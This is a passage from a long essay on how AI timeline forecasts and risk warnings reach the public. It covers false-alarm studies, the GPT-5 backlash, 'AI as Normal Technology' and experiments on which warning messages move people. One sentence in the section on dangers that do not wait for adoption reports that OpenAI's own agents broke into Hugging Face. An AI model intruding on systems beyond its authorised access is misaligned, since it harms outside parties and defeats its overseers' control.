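Each further miss also lowers trust. If three deadlines pass without the event, each after an honest 30% forecast, trust should be down to about 27%, provided that the forecasts are independent. Real AI forecasts are not independent, because the same delay can make all of them miss, so several misses in a row are weaker evidence than they seem. If the event does happen after the first 30% forecast, trust should jump to about 94%, though with superintelligence that may be too late to be useful.

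The example assumes that people remember forecasts and revise their beliefs as a statistician would, and it leaves out how forecasts reach them. Surprising predictions spread further than dull ones, so the public mostly hears from the forecasters with the earliest dates. Even if every forecaster in a field were well calibrated, the public would still see one deadline after another pass.

### Tornado sirens and hurricane evacuations

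Most research on real false alarms concerns weather warnings, and the results are mixed. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, analysed tornadoes in the United States between 1986 and 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of warnings had been false, even after accounting for other differences. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. The natural explanation is that people who have sheltered needlessly several times are slower to shelter again, though the study counted casualties and did not observe how people responded to warnings.

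In *Crying Wolf* (1998), Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found much less of this effect. In the summer of 1996, officials in the Carolinas called for evacuations before Hurricane Bertha and again, less than two months later, before Hurricane Fran. Both storms came ashore in North Carolina, so many people in South Carolina had left home unnecessarily. When Dow and Cutter surveyed residents, few said the earlier false alarm had affected their decision about Fran. They had weighed the storm, the safety of their homes and their family's circumstances. People don't always know what influences them, so these answers may understate the effect.

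The two results may be compatible. A family that flees a hurricane can watch on television as it wrecks a town up the coast, and will probably conclude that the forecasters were right about the danger and slightly wrong about the place. A family that shelters from a tornado that never forms sees no such evidence that the danger was real.

If AI forecasts work the same way, how much harm a missed date does depends on what people see when it passes. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, but AI systems are visibly doing much of the work in AI companies, the miss would resemble the hurricane. If progress has stalled and AI office assistants still make the same mistakes, it would resemble the tornado siren.

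Neither study's findings apply closely to AI, however. People in tornado country have had many warnings and know that tornadoes are real, so they can learn how often the warnings are correct. Nobody has lived through the arrival of superintelligence, so there are no correct predictions to weigh against the missed ones. Weather warnings also come from a public agency with nothing to sell, and following them means spending an hour in the basement or a few days in a motel. AI warnings come from rival companies, former employees and small non-profits, and acting on them could be expensive and take years. These differences suggest that a false alarm about AI would damage trust more than one about the weather, but no study has measured this.

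### Whether to name a year at all

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, but they refuse to say when it will arrive. In the book's online supplement, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, they treat the arrival of superintelligence as an easy call and its date as a hard one. Similarly, in 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard could warn the US government that nuclear weapons were possible, but he could not have said that the first would be ready to test in six years.

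They support this with forecasts that failed badly. In 2021, Metaculus users expected "truly general AI" in 2049. A year later they expected it in 2037, and a year after that in 2033. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it won one that July. These forecasts all expected progress to be too slow, while people who published predictions about 2025 mostly expected it to be too fast. Errors in both directions strengthen the case that dates are hard to predict. Yudkowsky and Soares add that there may never be a moment when everyone can see that superintelligence is near and still has time to act, so anyone who waits for a reliable date might get it too late.

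If a person warns about AI without naming a year, no single year's events can count for or against the warning. The audience still has to decide how much to give up and how soon. A government that expects superintelligence in five years should probably accept sacrifices that would be foolish if it were sixty years away. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem by arguing that the danger is so great that the world should stop developing it in either case. That works for readers who accept the argument about the danger, but those who are unsure need some idea of the timing.

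Some campaigners for a pause want to leave timelines out of their advocacy. They think a pause makes sense whether dangerous AI is three years away or fifteen, so they see no need to settle which. A date, they argue, leads people to quibble with the forecast instead of considering the danger, and it frightens newcomers without giving them anything to do. They have also seen colleagues abandon projects that would have produced results in 2029 and spend months looking for quicker ones, which were usually worse.

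These are good reasons for someone whose proposal doesn't depend on the date, but many proposals do because they take years to prepare. Careful forecasts have also persuaded some officials who would otherwise have worked on other problems, and a specific claim can help people stop feeling that AI is vaguely inevitable.

The philosopher Toby Ord prefers to state the uncertainty openly. He thinks scientists shouldn't wait for strong evidence before speaking, as they usually do, when the stakes are so high and policymakers need whatever partial evidence exists. He suggests telling policymakers that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040.

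Ord's sentence is hard to mistake for a deadline. If 2030 passes uneventfully, nobody who understood it has reason to feel misled, but if 2040 does too, the forecasters will have been wrong on the record. The sentence's weakness is the phrase "can't rule out", which fits a 1% chance as well as a 30% one. A probability would be more useful to listeners deciding how much to spend on preparation. Admitting uncertainty seems to work better with officials, who are used to ranges, than in casual conversation with friends.

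The best argument for naming a year is that it makes a forecast testable and gets it noticed. *AI 2027* gave specific numbers, which allowed its team to publish a grade of the predictions and critics to attack that grade. A forecast of "soon" could not be graded this way. With a vaguer date in its title, the scenario would almost certainly not have reached the vice president.

Whether the attention gained by naming a year is worth the risk depends on how confident people think the speaker is. Suppose that an undated warning reaches one million people, half of whom trust the speaker, and that naming a year triples the audience. If the year passes without the predicted event and people had heard "30%", about 1.25 million still trust the speaker, compared with 500,000 if no date had been given. If they had heard "90%", fewer than 280,000 do. The tripling is invented, but the example shows why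 the probability belongs next to the date and not in a footnote. "One chance in three by the end of 2027" is less exciting than "AI 2027", but a journalist who repeats it cannot easily leave out the uncertainty.

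## Why everyday use hides the pace of progress

People judge even a carefully worded forecast against what they see when they open a chatbot. In December 2025, *Silicon Valley's tone-deaf take on the AI backlash will matter in 2026* (Goldman, 2025) described a common frustration among people who build AI that outsiders think progress has stalled or that the technology produces only "useless slop". Those outsiders are often describing their own experience correctly. Someone can use a chatbot every day for a year and notice little change while the best systems improve enormously on tests.

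### The reception of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4. *ChatGPT-5 underwhelming you?* (Smith, 2025) reports that Sam Altman compared GPT-3 to a high-school student. Altman promised that GPT-5 would be "a legitimate Ph.D.-level expert in anything". Gary Marcus used that phrase against him in criticism quoted in The Week's *GPT-5*.

Users quickly found that GPT-5 made mistakes no expert would make. Quartz lists a map that labelled Oklahoma "Gelahbrin", a timeline with a president called "Willian H. Brusen", and a wrong solution to 5.9 = x + 5.11. According to The Edge Singapore, the model also counted three b's in "blueberry".

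Some of the anger at GPT-5's launch was about OpenAI withdrawing its older models without warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a user who said that one of them, GPT-4o, had helped with anxiety and depression. Three days after the launch, Altman said OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back. But other people drew conclusions about the pace of progress. William Falcon, who runs the software company Lightning AI, said that each earlier version had been a massive jump but "Four to five was not noticeably better", as Goldman reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (2025).

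By METR's measure, GPT-5 could complete tasks about sixty times as long as GPT-4 could. Falcon and METR can both be right, because people were comparing GPT-5 with different models. OpenAI had already released much of the improvement in earlier models, including o3 in April 2025, so people who used o3 saw only a small step. Those who had used only GPT-4o could have seen a large one, but ChatGPT now had a "router" that chose between weaker and stronger versions of GPT-5 for each question, and it often chose badly in the first days.

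The critics had good reason to conclude that OpenAI had oversold GPT-5. OpenAI's launch graphs were misleading, and *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that GPT-5 scored 9.9% on one set of visual puzzles, while Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, scored 16%. But the further conclusion that the whole field had hit a wall soon looked wrong, as METR's best estimate of the longest time horizon more than tripled within six months.

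### Solved tasks and invisible gains

People tend to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, a habit known as the *AI effect*. Less than three weeks after AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, people were sharing proof that the newest chatbot could not count the b's in "blueberry". Researchers at Stanford University wrote in their 2026 AI Index that models can win Olympiad gold "but still can't reliably tell time", as quoted in VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* (2026). In early 2025, the gold medal would have been more surprising than the failure to tell time.

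It can be sensible to change one's mind about what a test shows. Arvind Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* give the example of the bar exam. An AI system that passes it shows some ability, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. It is less sensible to forget that one expected the system to fail. In *Exponentially counterintuitive*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski suggests that after COVID-19, people who had been unable to imagine exponential growth were also reluctant to remember that failure. He recommends writing predictions down, even privately, and comparing them with what happens.

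Many of the largest gains also come in work that few people can judge. The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath Tier 4, a test of research-level mathematics. When Epoch introduced it in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of the 50 problems. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Epoch had corrected errors by then, and the newer set has 43 problems, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the corrections probably account for little of the rise.

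Few people have a use for problems hard enough to reveal recent progress in AI, or could tell a right answer from a confident wrong one. Someone who asks a chatbot to plan a week of meals won't notice a difference since July 2025, because the task was already easy enough for it to do well. Programmers notice more because they give AI harder work and can run the code to see if it works. *2025 in Review* (Breunig, 2025) describes a growing gap in perception between people who use AI for quantitative work and those who use it for qualitative work. Part of the reason is that developers can most easily train a system on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

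Experts can miss progress too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* observes that AI is outpacing the tests designed to measure it. Once a system scores 98% on a test, that test can't show whether its successor is slightly better or ten times better.

### Weaker models and memorable mistakes

Most people do not use the strongest systems. Since late 2024 the leading companies have sold "reasoning models", which work through a problem in many intermediate steps before they answer. Willison (2025) quotes figures that Altman gave a few days after GPT-5's launch. Before the launch, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and only 7% of people on the $20-a-month Plus plan used a reasoning model on a given day. Afterwards the shares rose to 7% and 24%. GPT-5's router helped, but more than nine in ten free users still did not use a reasoning model on a given day. A reviewer quoted in Mowshowitz's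 *GPT-5s Are Alive* said that a surprising number of people had never seen AI's real abilities because they were "stuck on GPT-4o".

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) says the model matched or beat experts in roughly half of the cases on a test of professional tasks. OpenAI ran the test at a high "reasoning effort", which it describes as the upper bound of what a user might experience. Fast Company's *You're using ChatGPT all wrong* (2025) attributes much of the gap between OpenAI's expectations and the public's reaction to the difference between that setting and everyday use. The headline unfairly blames users, though, since few people would guess that a model named o3 was better than one named 4o.

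A single foolish error can also outweigh many successes, because people post ridiculous answers online but rarely post correct ones. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users when GPT-5 came out. If each had asked one question a week, and only one answer in a million was ridiculous, there would still have been 700 ridiculous answers to post every week.

Individual users may not notice when a chatbot improves a lot. Suppose someone asks 50 questions a week and the chatbot gets 98% right, so she sees about one mistake a week. With a new model that makes half as many mistakes, she would see about one every two weeks. She could easily miss that large improvement, especially if the next mistake is an embarrassing one.

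Spelling mistakes are poor evidence about a chatbot's other abilities, because chatbots process text in chunks of several letters. But users are right to care about errors in general, since a person who catches an obvious mistake has reason to doubt the answers she can't check. VentureBeat reports from the same Stanford index that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, fail about one in three attempts on structured tests. A February 2026 paper by Narayanan, his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor and others, summarised by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), proposes that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind.

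### Two essays for people outside the industry

Some insiders have tried to explain to the public what it was missing. Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher who had worked on the game-playing system AlphaGo, published *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* on his blog in September 2025, a few weeks after the GPT-5 backlash. He said he was often surprised by how little public discussions reflected current progress. He complained that people chat with two successive models, notice no difference and conclude that progress is over. He compared them to the commentators who treated COVID-19 as a remote possibility long after the trend was clear.

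Schrittwieser's remedy was to look at measurements instead of conversations. He extended METR's trend and predicted that by mid-2026 models would work on their own for a full eight-hour day. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, so his prediction appears to have come true months early. However, the estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". The estimate is also for the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time, which is a low standard for working alone all day.

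He also predicted that at least one model would match human experts across many industries before the end of 2026. He based this on GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic job tasks. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes GDPval as unusually well made but calls forecasting job automation from benchmarks "fundamentally flawed". GDPval gives the system a clear brief and the files it needs, but in many jobs much of the work is finding out what the client wants.

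Matt Shumer, who runs OthersideAI, a company that sells an AI writing assistant, reached a far larger audience with "Something Big Is Happening," which he posted on X in February 2026. According to its Wikipedia article, it has reportedly received more than 80 million views, though a view on X doesn't necessarily mean that someone read all 5,000 words. Fortune reprinted a shorter version.

In *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) writes that he had been giving friends and family "the polite, cocktail-party version" and now owed them the honest one. He says he tells the AI what app he wants, leaves his computer for four hours and comes back to finished work that is "usually perfect". He expects lawyers, accountants and doctors to have the same experience within one to five years. His account is much more vivid than a time horizon. He says readers may have missed this progress because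 they tried ChatGPT in 2023 or use the free version.

Shumer exaggerates when he says the free version is "over a year behind" what paying customers have. OpenAI had moved free users to GPT-5 only six months earlier, though they seldom reached its stronger versions.

Shumer's evidence also comes mostly from his own work in software, a favourable case because an AI system can run a program to see whether it works, but has no similar way to test whether a judge will uphold a contract. Demonstrations can mislead even in software. In May 2026 Google announced that AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, noticed that the "single prompt" had grown to many thousands of lines, and that Google had released neither the code nor the records of the run.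 They still counted the experiment as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck. Shumer's story can likewise be counted as evidence of progress, with similar caution about what it shows.

According to Velikov's summary, the longer original, *Something Big Is Happening*, also cited independent evidence in the form of METR's measurements of doubling time horizons. Fortune's version left these out, so its readers got the testimony without the measurements that supported it.

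Shumer gives readers more to do than most people who warn about AI. He tells them to pay $20 a month for the best model, practise with it for an hour a day, build up savings and be careful about new debt. Saving is good advice under almost any forecast. The daily practice fits poorly with the rest of his argument, because he also says AI is improving at whatever people might retrain for. If that is true, starting early gives a worker an advantage for a few years at most, and none if everyone follows the advice. He doesn't ask readers to do anything as citizens, although he says a few hundred researchers are shaping the future.

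In *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Matt Shumer got right*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) accept that AI can complete complex tasks at record speed but call the tone of Shumer's essay irresponsible. Brown, in *AI Industry's Big Flaw*, complains that nobody in the industry "speaks normie". The essay's tens of millions of views suggest that Shumer communicated with ordinary people better than most, but nobody seems to have measured whether his readers changed their minds or their habits.

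### Is this February 2020?

Shumer thinks AI is now in the same "this seems overblown" phase as Covid in February 2020, when a person stockpiling toilet paper seemed to have spent too long in a strange corner of the internet. Three weeks later, the pandemic had changed the world. Schrittwieser makes nearly the same comparison.

A problem can grow while daily life looks normal, and waiting for it to become visible leaves a much larger problem to deal with. When COVID-19 cases were doubling every three days, a two-week delay meant facing about 25 times as many cases. If AI time horizons keep doubling every four months, a legislature that needs two years to pass a law will be regulating systems whose horizon is 64 times as long as when it began work on the law.

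The comparison with the pandemic fails when it comes to what causes the doubling. Early in the pandemic, epidemiologists knew how the virus spread and estimated that each infected person passed it to two or three others. They also knew that it would eventually stop spreading because people would become immune or avoid each other. METR's curve has no comparable mechanism behind it. It rises because companies spend more and researchers keep finding improvements, and nobody can calculate when either will slow down.

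Epidemiologists also had rough estimates of the harm per case. Given a forecast of a million infections, a health minister could estimate how many hospital beds she would need and how many people would die. A time horizon can't be converted into harm this way, so an AI forecaster can predict the trend correctly and still leave the minister with no idea what to prepare for.

People also choose February 2020 as a comparison because they know how it ended. In April 2009, a new strain of swine flu was spreading between countries, but it killed far fewer people than officials had feared. People who felt calm that spring turned out to be mostly right. The comparison to 2020 can remind people that calm is sometimes a mistake, but it can't show that calm about AI is a mistake now.

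In *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, Pavón objects that the virus was "indifferent to human institutions", whereas AI reaches people through markets, regulation, purchasing decisions and liability rules. This is a strong objection to Shumer's forecast about jobs. A virus infects an office whether or not the manager approves, but somebody has to buy an AI accountant, connect it to the firm's records and take the blame for its mistakes.

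### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor gave the fullest version of this argument in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, explains that they place AI alongside electricity, the car and the internet. They deny, however, that its effects must arrive as quickly as its abilities improve.

Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, summarises their three stages. *Invention* produces a new language model, *innovation* turns it into a useful product such as a legal research tool, and *diffusion* is the long process of getting law firms to use it. AI companies can greatly speed up invention without much affecting diffusion, because firms still have to reorganise their work, train staff and satisfy regulators. The progress that excites insiders is mostly invention, which changes people's lives less than diffusion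 does.

If this is right, daily experience is good evidence about the things that matter most to ordinary people. An accountant may know nothing about FrontierMath, but she knows whether her firm has changed how it prepares accounts, whether the software makes errors she has to correct, and whether her colleagues have lost their jobs. An AI researcher in San Francisco knows none of this, because his everyday view of AI leaves out the third stage, just as hers leaves out the first.

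Tests of messier work support the accountant. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that in METR's original study no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the tasks, which most resembles real work. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* describes a test of simple computer use in which people typically took less than two minutes per task and succeeded about 73% of the time. The best AI systems when the essay appeared managed a little over 40%, although they could already do some hour-long programming tasks. Those scores are out of date, but they show how a worker could see AI fail at small chores in the same year that it did well on much longer tasks.

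The economic figures for 2026 also fit the essay's argument. Thompson, who disagrees with much of the essay, found in May that US economic growth was about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. The 2026 AI Index puts AI adoption at 88% of enterprises, but a firm can count as an adopter if only one department uses AI. *AI's Reliability Gap* observes that AI's effects on the economy "continue to border on nonexistent", even in software and translation, and suggests unreliability as one cause. Microsoft's *Five ways we're confusing AI capability and AI reality* reports that the company's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, warned in June 2026 against assuming that deployment advances as fast as the models do, although he has strong commercial reasons to say otherwise.

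People who ignored bolder predictions have done well so far. In Persuasion's interview with Narayanan (2026), the host, Yascha Mounk, recalls that in 2017 a man who is now very famous in Silicon Valley pointed out of a window at a green field and told him robots would be building skyscrapers there in eighteen months.

National averages could still hide early losses, for example among graduates whom firms stop hiring. An established accountant would not notice these losses either. AI can also spread quickly, as ChatGPT did when it reached 700 million weekly users in less than three years. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that most of these people use it only in limited ways, and Altman's figures on reasoning models support that reply.

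*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from 2026, argues that gradual impacts do not make AI normal, because a change can begin slowly and still be unlike anything before it. That is correct, so we cannot infer from a few quiet years what AI will eventually do. But someone deciding whether to retrain this year needs to know about the next few years, and the slow start is relevant evidence for that decision.

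### Dangers that do not wait for adoption

The argument from slow adoption applies only to effects that depend on adoption. Thompson accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the labour market but is much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. In their May 2026 reply to him, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they agree that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". One capable group with access to a strong model is enough. Sometimes no attacker is needed, as when OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, which LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses.

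AI research is another exception. A company that uses its own models to build better ones is both developer and customer, so it can skip most of the delays that hold back a law firm. METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before concerns this kind of use. An accountant would learn almost nothing about it from her daily work.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect rivals and freely downloadable models to match the leading systems within months, so they think restricting access would delay others little. They would rather make society more resilient by helping schools, hospitals and power grids find and fix weaknesses in their computers, and by screening orders for synthetic DNA. They point out that software tools have been "superhuman" at finding certain security flaws for years, and that defenders ended up benefiting from them.

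This is a reasonable plan, but it isn't a reason to relax. They expect a rough transition and admit that the US government is bad at the slow, cooperative work that resilience requires. If defenders get only a few months between when a dangerous ability appears and when it becomes widely available, hospitals need to start repairing their systems well before then. At that stage, their staff will still be using chatbots that can't count the b's in "blueberry" and will see little cause for alarm.

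## Experiments on what moves people

People whose own experience of AI doesn't alarm them will feel urgency only if someone else conveys it. Campaigners have argued for years about how to do this, mostly based on their own conversations with friends and audiences. Since 2024, several researchers have tested warnings more systematically. Their results suggest that giving an earlier date does little by itself, and that what a warning is about probably matters more.

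### Three dates for the same warning

Baobao Zhang, who ran the 2018 GovAI survey with Allan Dafoe, and Anil Menon, a political scientist at the University of California, Merced, tested the effect of dates directly. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) gives the abstract of their paper in The Journal of Politics. Zhang and Menon randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that people would lose their jobs to "transformative AI", with 2026, 2030 or 2060 as the date. The control group received no timeline.

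UC Merced's press release *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that the survey took place in March 2024, so the nearest date was less than three years away. The texts cited experts who thought AI could replace workers such as software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, and said how worried they were. They also rated several policies, including retraining, limits on automation and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone).

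Menon and Zhang found that, in general, people who read forecasts with nearer dates were no more concerned about losing jobs and no more supportive of any of these policies. This fits Zhang's earlier survey, in which asking about 10, 20 or 50 years did not change what people expected AI to do to jobs. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups, people who had read any forecast that AI might replace workers were modestly more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but their policy preferences were the same.

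UC Merced's press release contradicts itself on the main result. UC Merced wrote near the top that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but further down that people given imminent dates were not significantly more alarmed than those given distant ones. The abstract supports the second statement. UC Merced also reported that only the 2060 group worried significantly more about job loss than the control group, whereas most campaigners would expect nearer dates to cause more worry.

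This evidence is too weak to justify building a campaign around 2060. If three groups are each compared with the same control at the usual 5% significance level, there is up to a 14% chance that at least one will seem different by luck. Even if worry rises significantly in one group and not in another, the two groups may not differ significantly from each other.

Menon and Zhang suggest that the distant date may have seemed more believable. A legal clerk who read in March 2024 that AI would take her job by 2026 might have dismissed the forecast and not worried. She would have been right to dismiss it, since most legal clerks were still working in the autumn of 2026.

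Their experiment drew on *construal level theory*, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed. The theory holds that people picture distant events abstractly and near ones in concrete detail. A worker who expects to lose her job in 2026 should therefore picture paying rent and applying for jobs, while one who expects to lose it in 2060 should think of something vague, such as "the future of work". If concrete pictures are more worrying, the nearest date should have caused the most worry.

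However, Trope and Liberman count time as only one kind of *psychological distance*, which is how far off something feels. Place and likelihood are others, so an unlikely event feels remote even if its date is close. A speaker who changes 2060 to 2026 brings the event nearer in time but may make it seem less likely, and the two effects could easily cancel out. The experiment is therefore a poor test of the theory, but a good test of the common advice to make AI feel closer by giving an earlier date.

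It is less clear how people would respond if they believed the date. According to the release, the texts hardly changed participants' estimates of when job losses would come. One paragraph attributed to experts was not enough to convince most of them, so they never reached the question of what to do about the forecast. Someone who became convinced over several months that AI would replace her in two years might well demand new policies.

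The study could also have missed small effects. If each group had about 610 people, the study had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one-sixth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers typically vary), and would usually have missed a difference half that size. Naming a near date is unlikely to have a large benefit, but a small one could still matter to a campaign that reaches millions.

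The policy result may partly reflect people wanting to see losses before they commit themselves. Voters polled by the magazine The Argument said they would support a jobs guarantee or a basic income if AI caused the widespread problems people fear. They opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. The public seems willing to support large measures once it sees losses. Waiting that long is reasonable for unemployment benefits but dangerous for anything that takes years to build. The magazine's staff were unsure how much they could learn from a hypothetical question, and thought opinion might move much further if the losses came.

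### Eighteen messages and a ranking

Trippenbach and colleagues compared topics rather than dates. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. The 18 messages included three each about jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and extinction.

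Participants saw four of the messages at a time, selected at random, picked the most and the least compelling, and repeated this 15 times. Each answer gives a participant's preference for five of the six possible pairs. For example, if she sees messages A, B, C and D and picks A as the most compelling and D as the least, she prefers A to the other three and prefers B and C to D. Only her preference between B and C is unknown.

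Each message appeared about 3,500 times across the survey. The simplest way to score a message is to subtract its picks as worst from its picks as best, then divide by the number of times it appeared. A message that appeared 1,000 times, with 400 picks as best and 150 as worst, would score 0.25. A score of zero means people picked the message as best and worst equally often.

This method forces people to choose between messages, while ratings let them call everything important. When GovAI asked Americans to rate 13 problems in governing AI one at a time, they rated all 13 as important. But scores based on choices only show how messages compare with each other. If every participant found the jobs messages slightly more compelling than the extinction messages, they would choose jobs every time, just as they would if they found the extinction messages not compelling at all. The lowest-ranked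 message might therefore still persuade many people, and the highest-ranked one might persuade very few.

Messages about jobs came first on average, and messages about children came second. The three messages about children did about equally well, so that theme seems to work however campaigners phrase it. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest participants. Inequality and mental health did worse, and extinction came last.

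A single bad message could lower a whole theme's average. One of the three about mental health read "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average would have risen to zero. Extinction also had only three messages, so its last place might be partly due to their wording. But it was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, which makes unlucky wording a less likely explanation. It ranked fourth of six among adults aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract describes it as last in every group.

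Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and Blue State, a campaign agency, and they want the public to press governments on AI. They still had good reason to want a correct answer, because a campaign built on the wrong theme would waste their money. But they also wrote the messages, and someone who expects messages about extinction to fail may unintentionally write them less well. They tried to limit this by making the messages similar in length.

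People are also not very good at predicting what will make them act. In the group's own focus groups, participants cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. The jobs theme, which ranked first, could therefore lead people to retrain instead of contacting their representative. Participants also repeatedly brought up teenagers who had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. Few people would expect a child to deal with such a danger alone, so the children theme may lead to political action more easily even though it ranked second.

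None of the 18 messages varied the date, so the ranking cannot show whether "AI may take your job by 2028" does better than "AI may take your job". Menon and Zhang's result suggests the difference would be small.

### A warning about office jobs

The most prominent warning of this kind came in May 2025, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. Students and their parents would know at once that this concerned them, which is not true of a forecast of high-level machine intelligence.

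Amodei's warning also included a date, so it is a real-world example of a combination nobody has tested in an experiment, a familiar subject with a near deadline. It received a great deal of attention, but his position as head of a leading AI company may explain that just as well as the subject or the date. His range of one to five years is cautious in that nobody can call it wrong before the middle of 2030. It is also so wide that a first-year student and a graduating one might need different plans.

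Warnings about jobs can also assign blame. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, by the Institute for Family Studies, a US think tank, reports how voters responded to public figures' statements about AI without knowing who had made them. One of the two statements with the highest net agreement described AI as working "against the working man, his liberty and his worth" and helping to install a rich and powerful elite. Only 32% agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen's statement that developing AI is a moral obligation, and 31% disagreed.

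This version turns a private problem into a political one, because people can't escape rule by an elite by retraining. Trippenbach and colleagues reached a similar view from their surveys and focus groups, in which many people saw AI as one more part of an economic system that was already failing them. But the statement combines wages, liberty and the rich, so someone may agree with it because she dislikes billionaires, without having any opinion about AI. It also doesn't include a timeframe.

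### Death, worry and fear

Trippenbach and colleagues give exponential growth bias as one reason extinction did so badly. Another comes from *terror management theory*, which psychologists developed in the 1980s. It holds that reminders of death make people anxious, and they defend themselves by clinging to their existing beliefs and their self-esteem. On this view, a title such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gets people's attention and then makes them reject the message.

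In a classic experiment on terror management theory, participants write about either their own death or a neutral topic, such as watching television. They then read one essay that praises the United States and another that criticises it. The theory predicts that Americans who have written about death will favour the patriotic author more strongly. Many Labs 4, a large attempt to repeat one of these experiments in 21 laboratories, found no such effect, even where experts on the theory had advised on the procedure. Supporters replied that the effect appears if you count only the laboratories that recruited as many people as planned. The theory may still be partly right, but it is an unreliable basis for advice to campaigners.

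People's reluctance to think about dying can't be the whole reason they passed over extinction, because it doesn't fit the ranking well either. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which concern death on an enormous scale, did better than messages about inequality, and the children theme drew some of its force from real deaths.

Trippenbach and colleagues' third explanation, the *self-reference effect*, is more convincing. People remember information better when they can relate it to themselves. Most people have a job or know a child, but nobody has lost control of a superintelligent machine. The researchers use the effect to explain why *The Day After*, the 1983 film about nuclear war, did move its audience. Many viewers remembered the Second World War, and almost all had seen pictures of Hiroshima.

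Internet searches show a similar pattern. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low from 2021 to 2025, with a small peak when the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in a chatbot. The researchers acknowledge that search data are volatile, and a person may search for a news story without wanting to do anything about it. Still, Raine's death seems to have led more people to look up regulation than the governments' 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park did.

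Another popular idea is the *finite pool of worry*, which holds that people can only worry so much, so a new fear has to displace an old one. The psychologist Elke Weber, who has written about the idea and climate change, cites farmers in Argentina who became more worried about the climate and less worried about politics, although the political risks had not shrunk. If the idea is right, a warning about extinction has to compete with worries about rent, whereas a warning about jobs adds to a worry people already have.

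Evidence from the pandemic gives less support to the idea that one worry displaces another. Sisco, Weber and colleagues found that people who worried more about COVID-19 tended to worry more about other risks too, including climate change. Attention to the climate did shrink, since people posted less about it as they posted more about the virus. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about AI catastrophe did not consistently reduce concern about AI's present harms. People seem to take on new concerns easily but have trouble making them priorities, which would explain why AI can worry most people and still rank low among their priorities.

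*Fear appeals* are messages that describe a danger in order to change what people do. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of more than a hundred papers and found that, on average, fear appeals moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the desired direction. The team found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, which may give some comfort to campaigners who worry about frightening people. The messages worked better when they also told people what they could do and assured them that it would help. They also worked better for one-time actions, such as getting a vaccination, than for habits people have to keep up.

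Most of these messages concerned personal dangers that people could reduce on their own. A seat belt protects a driver whether or not anyone else wears one, but one person's letter to a legislator will not stop a company from training a model. Asking people to write can still be worthwhile, but campaigners have to explain how many letters would be enough and what the legislator could do with them.

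By this standard, most warnings about AI are badly designed. The pause letter and the one-sentence statement of 2023, for example, gave ordinary readers nothing to do. A timeline makes this omission worse, because people who are told that the danger is two years away, but aren't told of anything they can do about it, have a good reason to think about something else.

### Warnings that did change minds

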